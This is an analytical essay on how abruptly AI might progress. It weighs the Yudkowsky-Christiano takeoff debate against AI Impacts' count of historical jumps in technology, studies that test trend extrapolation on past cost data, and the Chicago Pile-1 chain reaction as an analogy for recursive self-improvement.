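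Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether a forecast by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had failed, because they took different dates from it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that if computing power kept growing at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for humanlike AI before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of humanlike AI in about 2010. He thought Moravec had been right about computer chips but wrong about AI, because he had left out the algorithms. Christiano read the book as pointing to about 2030 or later, which could make Moravec one of the most accurate forecasters of the time. But he granted that Moravec had no very good reason to care about the cheap computer rather than the expensive one.

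They also disagreed about human evolution. Christiano thought that someone watching 20,000 years ago could have seen brains, and then culture, changing faster and faster, and could have expected an enormous transformation within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone without hindsight would have noticed that trend. He thought people who favor smooth forecasts would have pointed out that humans could still eat only as much as their surroundings provided, and that their handaxes were unimpressive.

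Christiano predicted how their next argument of this kind would go. AI would suddenly do something new, and he would say that it fit the trend found by applying older methods to the same task. Yudkowsky would object that nobody had been measuring the task before. Christiano would reply that nobody had bothered because the older methods were not worth using.

All three statements could be true, so it helps to ask when someone drew the trend line. Anyone making a forecast before AlphaGo could have used the 2014 graph of Go. A line first drawn after an event can't show that the event was predictable, though people can still test it against later results.

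### Confident about the end, silent about the approach

Yudkowsky claimed to know little about what would happen before the end. Christiano pointed out that if their methods gave the same predictions until then, neither could have the better record. Cotra added that two people who expected AGI at such different times ought to disagree about something that would happen before 2030.

Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky could name other deep changes that were predictable even though the visible trends pointed elsewhere, or whether AGI was the only one. He found it odd that a deep truth about AGI would surprise people like him when no other fact about the world did. Yudkowsky had said earlier that he expected AGI to be unlike other technologies, and that this was largely why he expected a disaster.

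A theory can correctly predict an end point while revealing little about how things get there, as the physics of boiling does for a kettle. People trust that physics because they have boiled many kettles, but nobody has built an AGI, so support for Yudkowsky's theory has to come from other cases. Ngo had asked him earlier that month for successful predictions in such cases. Yudkowsky and Christiano did name a few signs that would shift their views, such as how much companies spend on a single AI model.

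### Changed minds and private arguments

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and its predecessors influenced people in opposite directions. In a document he discussed with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before these models appeared. He now saw a continuous range between memorizing patterns and general intelligence, because a system that has to memorize more and more patterns needs to start understanding them. He thought this fitted the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's position did, but admitted that making the argument after the fact weakened it.

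Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had refuted Hanson, who expected AI to consist of many specialized tools. He said events from 2015 to 2020 had gone further toward his side of their debate than he had expected, and he counted this as a mistake on his part. He thought years of arguing with Hanson had made him too cautious about how early AI would become general.

Both reactions to GPT-3 make sense. It could do many things without a separate design for each, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's picture. It was also general while still weak, as Christiano had said early systems would be. Yudkowsky answered that its generality was shallow and that a deeper kind was still to come.

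Christiano said he had changed his mind on a narrower point. He had assumed that chimpanzees would be far less intelligent than the effect of brain size on intelligence among people would predict. When a rough calculation did not show this, he took brain size more seriously as the explanation for human intelligence. OpenAI has also moved from the abrupt view toward the gradual one.

Some of the arguments that persuaded the participants were never made public. Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky was extrapolating from the gap between chimpanzees and humans without explaining what had caused it. Yudkowsky replied that he had a more detailed picture, including particular abilities that systems like GPT-3 lacked, but would not publish it because it might help people build AGI. Christiano wrote in "Takeoff Speeds" that researchers could probably already build an AI able to learn without limit, though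 uselessly slowly. He said his reasons were too complicated to explain there and that his case didn't depend on them. Readers who haven't seen these arguments can reasonably be less certain than either man.

There may also be psychological reasons, though these are conjecture. Yudkowsky suspected that people accept abstract arguments for smooth progress because they find them comforting. Bensinger wondered whether gradualists think people are biased toward expecting sudden change, since the world keeps turning out to be more continuous than people expect. These guesses involve opposite biases, and neither is evidence about what AI will do.

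## How often past technologies jumped ahead of trend

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly from single examples, such as the Wright brothers' aircraft and AlphaGo. AI Impacts had already searched the history of technology for sudden jumps to learn how common they are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, begun in 2015 and last substantially revised in April 2020, lists ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once. Other researchers have tested how well forecasters would have done by extrapolating past trends.

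### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of trend, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered readers a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures with a historical record, avoiding any that nobody cares about. For cotton gins, which remove seeds from cotton, they could have used the pounds cleaned per worker per day, the cost, or the number of injuries. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished. The published results cover 38 trends in 21 areas, although the introduction to the group's summary post puts the number of trends at 37.

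For each new data point, the researchers estimated the earlier rate of progress, usually as a straight line or as steady percentage growth. They then worked out how many years of progress at that rate the new point represented, and subtracted the years that had passed.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, jumped about 140 years ahead of trend in 1987. The first one, found in 1911, worked at up to about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the highest working temperature was 35 kelvin, an average rise of about 0.41 kelvin a year. A new material reached 93 kelvin in 1987, a one-year gain of 58 kelvin that would have taken about 141 years at the old rate.

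The size of a jump depends on the shape of the trend line. If the researchers had instead assumed exponential growth, at about 2.9% a year, the same jump would have been only about 34 years. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the Royal Navy's ships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

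AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth more. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend, since a new data point can easily miss a trend line drawn through a few scattered points. The group found 63 events that produced 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and another five produced moderate robust ones. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, warned that much of the data was unreliable, but said she would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten.

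### The ten largest clear jumps

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once | Likely source of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Size |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Known method reached a new distance |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 | Size |
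| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | Known method reached a new distance |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 | Unusual purpose |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Known method reached a new distance |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | Size, with a new design theory |
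| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 | Physical theory and huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets reached a new distance |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 | Surprise |

The last column sorts the jumps roughly, based largely on the causes that Grace suggests. Some happened because somebody decided to build something enormous. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was worth building. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy in return for range. Its shells rose about 25 miles.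 Perhaps engineers could have reached that height earlier but had no reason to. Jumps like these are better evidence of what people wanted than of a sudden advance in knowledge.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 was abrupt for a different reason. Aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years before one could fly that far, so the record for crossing the Atlantic reflected all those gains at once. The Wright brothers' first aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable likewise extended a method that already worked on land. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

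Someone could have forecast the ballistic missile's jump by combining theory with trend lines. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it starts out very fast. Grace calculates a minimum of about 7,000 knots, when the previous record for carrying a weapon across was 288. Anyone who knew this and saw rockets improving faster than aircraft could have predicted a jump hundreds of years ahead of trend, but they couldn't have worked out its date from the mechanics alone. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a jump that physical theory revealed in advance. The engineer of the George Washington Bridge relied on an unconfirmed theory about how stiff a long deck had to be, so theory made that jump possible.

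### The superconductor that theory seemed to rule out

In 1957 physicists developed BCS theory, a successful explanation of superconductivity. Physicists apparently took it to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that did so at 35 kelvin, and a related ceramic reached 93 kelvin the following year. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record passed 130 kelvin within seven years of the first discovery, and the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Extrapolation had also failed, since the old trend would not have reached 93 kelvin until about 2127. But the trend at least implied continued increases, while the theory seemed to set a limit just before the largest advance in the field's history. BCS theory still describes conventional superconductors well, and the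 mistake was to apply its supposed limit to materials that work differently. Even the limit for conventional materials is hard to derive. In 2025 researchers at the Centro de Física de Materiales in Spain were still calculating the highest temperature at which these materials could superconduct at ordinary pressure.

### What the count implies for AI

AI Impacts picked these trends because somebody suspected a jump, so its figures overstate how often jumps happen. The group treats the figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It adds that it examined some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods. Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the ten are not independent.

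The base rate of large jumps is very different when measured by year than by share of progress. On average, each trend had a large robust jump about once in a thousand years, which makes one in the next twenty years seem very unlikely, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The yearly rate is low partly because some records include thousands of years with almost no progress. For someone who expects AI to advance a long way soon, the share of progress is the better guide, and it implies up to about a one in seven chance that a given level of ability arrives in a large jump.

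Even that figure is for jumps that would be almost inconceivable in a fast-moving field. If a score doubles every year, a century of progress multiplies it by about 10³⁰, and ten years multiplies it by about a thousand. A two-year jump would quadruple it, which might matter a great deal to people testing an AI system for dangerous abilities, but AI Impacts would not have counted it. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about jumps of a few years in AI.

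Gradualists can point out that jumps were more common in features of products that are desirable but not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts classed 16 of the 38 trends this way, and these had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. The three trends that best reflected overall value had none, although their data were poor. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, also had none. This is roughly what Christiano would expect if progress is smoothest on the things that people try hardest to improve. But Grace did not measure effort directly, and she listed its effect as an open question.

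Grace also concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern holds, a jump suggests that faster progress will follow, and a forecaster who assumes the old rate will resume may be wrong for years. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking.

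A later AI Impacts post, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible, but that the technology then improves quickly. In the comments, one reader defended theory, arguing that people could have predicted the power of a nuclear weapon from the masses of atoms, but not by extrapolating from the power of earlier explosives.

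The post's author replied that lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over other lights, yet the first laser was not very useful. Its inventors could cheaply build a poor one and improve it, while the makers of the first bombs had to use extremely scarce material. The reply is good because it separates how powerful a technology can become from how abruptly it becomes useful. For AI, this means the cost of building weaker versions matters. Companies already sell many of these, which favors the gradualists unless the decisive improvement is missing from them.

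### Testing extrapolation on past data

The simplest way to test trend extrapolation is hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date and checking it against what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) did this for the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They included every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of suitable data, so they did not select for suspected jumps.

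The researchers compared six formulas. Moore's law, in the general form they used, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

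The two laws performed similarly because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, and production doubles every two years. Costs then fall by 20% every two years, and nobody can tell from the data whether time or production is responsible. If production started doubling every six months, Wright's law would predict costs falling four times as fast, while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one. The historical record therefore offers little help in predicting what happens when the effort behind a trend suddenly multiplies, which is the question that divides forecasters of recursive self-improvement.

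Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the average from past data and continues it from the latest cost. If K is the standard deviation of the shocks, τ (tau) is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data, then:

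variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the shocks, which are permanent and so add up. Each shock has a variance of K², so the sum of τ shocks has a variance of τK². The second term comes from error in estimating the true average change, which has a variance of K²/m when the estimate is based on m years. The forecaster repeats that error every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ²K²/m.

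Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar panels, in which costs had fallen by about 10% a year and K was 0.15. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 10 + 100/33, or about 13. Multiplying by K² gives a variance of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.54, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7. The central forecast is that costs fall to 37% of their starting level, with a typical range of 21% to 63%. The table shows how the typical error grows and how much larger it would be with only five years of data.

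| Years ahead | Typical error with 33 years of data | Typical error with 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 20 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 4.5 |

Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, uncertainty about the trend itself contributes more than the shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond checked the model with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Squared errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but were roughly twice as large because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the typical ten-year error for solar panels from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.1. The hindcasts included several trends that had changed direction or speed, but these changes were not large or common enough to make extrapolation useless.

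Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If a measure of AI that doubles every year followed the same pattern, and had only five years of data, the typical error after ten years would be a factor of about 20, even if shocks did not come in runs. The central forecast would be a thousandfold gain, so the trend would still be informative, but it would only roughly predict when AI would reach a particular level.

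These tests probably make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The data also track the cost of existing products, so they can't show how well anyone would have predicted the arrival of a new kind of product.

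### Experts, models and trend lines

Extrapolation looks better when compared with expert judgment. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The ranges from simple models based on time or production contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, an institute involved in the work. But nearly all the forecasts were too pessimistic, probably because policies and markets had changed across the whole energy sector. The researchers warned against generalizing from a few related technologies over at most ten years.

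Detailed causal models can also do worse than a trend line. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way et al., 2022) found that models of the energy economy had assumed, on average, that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. This is a reason not to trust a model just because it is detailed, though neither these models nor the experts' judgments were deep theories of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind.

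Expert knowledge may be more useful for choosing a reference class than for forecasting directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts judge how complex a technology is and how much each unit needs customizing. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. In tests on solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

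Extrapolation involves choices too. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that equally defensible ways of setting up the calculation gave materially different forecasts, even with the same assumed rate of learning. A trend can also change speed. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) found that the cost of launching cargo into space follows Wright's law closely, but that since about 2010 each doubling of total cargo has reduced the cost more than before.

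Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a straight line that has held for years will often continue for another year or two. But in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of their book's online supplement, they object that people usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height. The hindcasting studies do not answer this objection. They show that someone could have forecast solar panel prices fairly well, but predicting the price at which solar power would displace coal requires a separate argument.

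### Historical evidence that could change minds

The most useful new evidence would be a sample of trends that researchers chose before looking at the data. Grace named this as an open question, along with whether jumps are rarer where people put more effort into improving the thing measured. If large jumps were as common in crowded, well-funded fields as in neglected ones, Christiano would lose his main reason for expecting AI to progress smoothly. People who expect an abrupt takeoff would need stronger reasons to treat AI as an exception if large jumps almost never happened in crowded fields. Grace also suggested studying the sizes of small steps. If they follow a regular distribution, researchers could estimate the chance of a rare large step from them.

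A better count of jumps might not change Yudkowsky's view much, because he doubts that we can learn anything about minds from bridges and ships. He would find it more relevant how well theories have predicted such jumps. To study this, researchers could collect predictions of sharp breaks from trend that someone derived from a simple general theory and published in advance. They would have to include the predictions that failed. AI Impacts started from suspected jumps, so its list includes nuclear weapons, which physicists foresaw, but it was not designed to find breakthroughs that theorists promised and nobody achieved.

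## The nuclear chain reaction as a precedent

Nuclear energy is the best-known case in which physicists used theory to predict a break from trend years before it happened. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a tiny change can have an enormous effect, while Christiano treats the atomic bomb as the upper limit on how abruptly AI might plausibly arrive. Records show fairly precisely what physicists learned from theory and what they had to measure.

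### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, between two and three neutrons. Some of these escape, other atoms absorb some without splitting, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes.

A few uranium nuclei also split spontaneously, so uranium always contains some stray neutrons. Suppose these start 100 fissions. If k is 0.9, those 100 cause 90 more, which cause 81, until the total approaches 1,000. For any k below 1, the total is the original number multiplied by 1 + k + k² + ..., which adds up to 1/(1 − k). This multiplier is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. A pile of uranium is critical when k reaches 1. When k is above 1, each generation of fissions is larger than the last, and the reaction grows until something stops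 it.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself make growth fast. At k = 1.001, a reaction needs about 690 generations to double. In a bomb, where a generation lasts a few billionths of a second, doubling takes about two millionths of a second. In the graphite of the first reactor, most neutrons took roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, so doubling would have taken a little under a second.

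The reaction grew far more slowly, because about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, seconds or even a minute after the fission. The reactor's highest k was 1.0006. Without the late neutrons it would have been about 0.994, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. Its intensity doubled about once a minute, and the operators could hold it steady by moving a rod in or out by hand. If k had passed about 1.0065, the reaction would have grown even without the late neutrons, too fast for any human operator to control.

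### What physicists could foresee

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said on 11 September 1933 that experiments had shown that the hope of releasing energy by splitting atoms was "moonshine", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). He was also reasoning from physics. Edward Teller, who later worked on the bomb, recalled for the archive Web of Stories that Rutherford had stressed how hard it is to bring nuclei close together. Nuclei do repel each other because of their electric charges, but neutrons have no charge. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

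Szilard foresaw the threshold five years before anyone discovered fission, but he did not know which element would work. Teller recalled that Szilard's patent wrongly relied on beryllium, at a time when physicists did not know atomic masses very accurately. Szilard also could not tell from the idea how much material a chain reaction would need, or when anyone would achieve one.

Otto Hahn's laboratory found evidence of fission in uranium in late 1938, and Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained it over Christmas. Some experts still doubted that a chain reaction was possible. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Enrico Fermi answered Szilard's idea with "Nuts!" and, when pressed, put its chances at 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares can find no physical argument for so low a figure and suspect that the idea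 just felt crazy to him. But a chain reaction in uranium was still a guess until experiments in 1939 showed that fission releases extra neutrons.

The next problem was how much uranium it would take. Rudolf Peierls worked out an accurate general formula for the critical mass within months of the discovery of fission, but he had no measured values to put into it (*Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*). In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) estimated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that Niels Bohr had predicted was the one that splits easily. They assumed that the fission cross-section, the target area each nucleus presents to a neutron, was 10⁻²³ square centimeters. A neutron would then travel an average of 2.6 centimeters before hitting a nucleus. They calculated a critical radius of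 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters, and a sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, according to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, so the estimate was too low by a factor of 77, mainly because Frisch and Peierls assumed too large a cross-section. In their calculation the mass is inversely proportional to the cube of the cross-section, so halving the cross-section would have made the answer eight times larger. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) finds that they assumed a value twenty times the one known in 1940, and also ignored how often neutrons bounce off nuclei without splitting them. If they had used the known value but still ignored the bouncing, they would have got almost five tonnes. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that their guess was not unreasonable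 at the time. But a calculation whose answer can range from 600 grams to five tonnes, depending on one poorly known input, is weak evidence of how hard a bomb would be to build.

The memorandum was nevertheless right about the most important point, that an aircraft could carry enough uranium-235 to destroy the center of a city. It led the British government to set up a committee, whose 1941 report strongly influenced the American program.

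### How Fermi found the critical layer

Fermi's team built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. It was their 31st experimental pile, and work on it began on 16 November 1942, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*. The team had used smaller piles to measure how well different arrangements of uranium and graphite multiplied neutrons. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, gives the resulting multiplication factor, k, as 1.07 for uranium metal and 1.03 to 1.04 for uranium oxide. These figures are for a pile of infinite size. A real pile loses neutrons through its surface, so it has to be large enough to keep k from falling below 1.

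Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, explains how the team predicted when the pile would become critical. Each night they left a piece of indium foil near the center of the unfinished pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity, A. A plot of A against the number of layers would have been hard to extrapolate, because A goes to infinity at the critical point. They therefore used theory to choose a better quantity to plot, R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius. If k were exactly 1 for a pile of infinite size, A would grow in proportion to R², and R²/A would stay constant. If k were greater than 1, R²/A would fall as the pile grew and reach zero at the critical size.

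| Layers built | Activity of the foil (A) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | No upper limit | – |

Someone who knew no nuclear physics could have noticed that the activity grew by about 11% a layer between layers 29 and 36. Extrapolating that rate would have given a reading of about 4,500 at layer 57, with no sign that anything special would happen there. In the last column, a straight line through the values at layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56, which is where Fermi's curve put the critical point. The team used theory to choose what to plot, then extrapolated the trend to predict when the change would come. They added one layer past that point and stopped.

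Even with the right variable, an early extrapolation would have predicted criticality seven layers too soon, since a straight line through the values at layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at layer 49. That error would have been on the safe side, and the team also kept strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium in the pile as it neared the critical size. They removed the strips once a day to check their progress. On 2 December 1942 they withdrew the last strip slowly and let the reaction climb to about half a watt before the safety rods stopped it.

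Measurement had greatly improved the forecasts by then. Fermi's figures imply that the experiments with smaller piles would have put the effective critical radius at about 367 centimeters, and the actual value was 355. The pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, but the designers had planned for more than they expected to need. Forecasts of dates had also improved. According to the encyclopedia article *Chicago Pile 1*, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, had proposed a schedule with a chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945. The reaction came a month early, and the first bomb test, in July 1945, came six months late. An account by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, records that the army was confident enough to commit millions of dollars and acquire land for its plants at Oak Ridge before the pile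 had worked.

### How abrupt the bomb was

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that people often confuse two sudden changes. One happens inside a single pile or bomb when k passes 1. The other is the jump in explosive power between generations of weapons. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful.

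In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace argues that the threshold explains very little of this jump, since chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions, and that most of it came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The weakest nuclear sources have about a thousand times more energy per kilogram than the most energetic chemicals, with nothing in between. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually from the discovery of fission to 1945, they would have made about a thousand years of progress, at the old rate, in seven years. The threshold does help explain why nobody built a feeble nuclear bomb first, because less than a critical mass doesn't explode. But someone who expects AI to jump as far as explosives did needs a counterpart to the energy gap as well as to the threshold, and Grace sees no obvious one.

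Nuclear weapons were less clearly also a jump in value for money. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The bombs of 1946 cost about $16,800 to manufacture for each ton of TNT they could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the nine bombs built by then. By this measure they were no advance. The evidence is thin, though, and the comparison somewhat favors TNT, because its price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

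Christiano used similar figures in his post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*. He estimated that nuclear and conventional explosives cost about the same for equal power during the war and probably for several years afterward, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper to use than firebombing. By his account, the bomb took about four years to build and another four to clearly overtake conventional explosives, while the economy took twenty years to double. He still thought the case for a discontinuity was much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. The laws of physics allow only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between them, and making a nuclear weapon weaker or less reliable doesn't make it much cheaper.

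Several readers objected to his measure. One argued that dollars per ton of TNT obscures the difference between nuclear and conventional bombing, because a single aircraft with a nuclear bomb could do what had taken a whole campaign. That reader proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target, which seems closer to what generals cared about and did change abruptly. Another reader pointed out that the United States had the only nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949 but did not manage to dominate the Soviet Union. It had fewer than 100 bombs even in 1948, and its bombers were slow. The same reader thought these limits made the bomb a poor analogy for AI, because software can be copied as soon as it exists. If so, AI could have its full effect sooner than the bomb did, though every copy of a large model still needs computers to run it.

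### What each side takes from it

Christiano wrote in "Takeoff Speeds" that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. In a later exchange with him, Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of self-improvement don't behave that smoothly, since a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 lead to hugely different outputs. He agreed that an almost critical pile had existed before the critical one, but only "one hour earlier". Earlier piles had produced hardly any power.

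The Chicago measurements confirm the arithmetic and show why two observers could disagree about how much warning there was. An observer who plotted R²/A could see the threshold approaching many layers in advance, while one waiting for a useful amount of power would have had no warning, since even the critical pile produced only half a watt on its first day.

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on each round of improvement being short. If each improvement in AI led to 1.001 further improvements and a round took three months, the rate of progress would take about 170 years to double. Neutrons in a pile multiply much faster than people can stack bricks, and AI would have to improve itself much faster than people improve it for the threshold to matter in the same way. Training runs and chip factories might act like delayed neutrons, slowing growth for as long as progress depends on them.

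Yudkowsky and Soares have since used the story mainly as an argument for caution. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, also from their book's supplement, they write that the experiment lacked most modern safety measures and went well because Fermi understood the physics in advance. He knew about the late neutrons, so he stopped at 1.0006 instead of going 0.65% further. They argue that nobody understands AI nearly that well, so nobody could stop in the right place. They add that even nuclear physicists made serious mistakes. The Castle Bravo bomb was three times as powerful as its designers expected because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react.

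Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine people stacking bricks that mysteriously warm one another, with scientists unable to agree on how many are too many. They think this disagreement should make everyone more worried, which is reasonable if there is a threshold within reach. The warmth shows that the bricks reinforce one another, but a pile of poor materials would also warm up and would never go critical, whatever its size. Fermi's team had already measured their materials and knew they were good enough.

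Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson. In a September 2021 discussion with colleagues, he said the bomb had arrived more abruptly than almost any other technology, but still not nearly as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected AGI to. He said it took years and tens of billions of today's dollars to develop, and would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to be a significantly better value than conventional weapons. He also thought it was no coincidence that the country that built it was outspending almost everyone else on weapons. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* puts the cost at $2 billion at the time, almost 1% of national output, with more than 100,000 people employed, and attributes much of the expense to the hurried schedule.

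Christiano then corrected his claim that the project took a large share of American military resources. He now recalled that the United States accounted for only about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the project for a couple of percent of total munitions spending. The correction weakens his argument a little, because it means a crowded, well-funded field produced a leap from a small part of its budget, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects of AI. Earlier in the discussion, Yudkowsky had remarked that even the atomic bomb could be made to look like business as usual by measuring destruction against the whole arms industry's spending.

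### What k would be for AI

Fermi could extrapolate because he could count neutrons, which are identical, and understood how the count depended on the size of the pile. The bricks in layer 50 also behaved much like those in layer 10. AI researchers lack these advantages. An AI system may differ from its predecessor in ways that change how well it does research, so past measurements may not apply to it.

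The closest equivalent of k is probably r, the returns to research effort, since progress accelerates when r is above 1, but its value is much less certain than k was in 1942. Another approach treats human researchers as the steady source of neutrons. If each improvement leads to k more through AI, total progress is 1/(1 − k) times what people would achieve alone. A doubled pace, which METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, would then mean a k of 0.5, and a tenfold pace would mean 0.9. A plot of one divided by the speed-up would be the counterpart of Fermi's curve, reaching zero at the threshold of k = 1. But a tool that sped up research without leading to better tools would give the same result with no chain reaction. The calculation also assumes that k stays fixed while people measure it.

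Yudkowsky doubted that such a graph was possible. When Christiano asked him in 2021 whether one could measure how fast researchers improve AI, he answered, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky said that would be cool to measure but was not obviously relevant to anything important. If he was right, his theory is in the same position as Szilard's in 1933. It may be correct that a threshold exists, but the theory can't be used to work out how far away the threshold is, and nobody has a measurement like the foil readings that would show it approaching.

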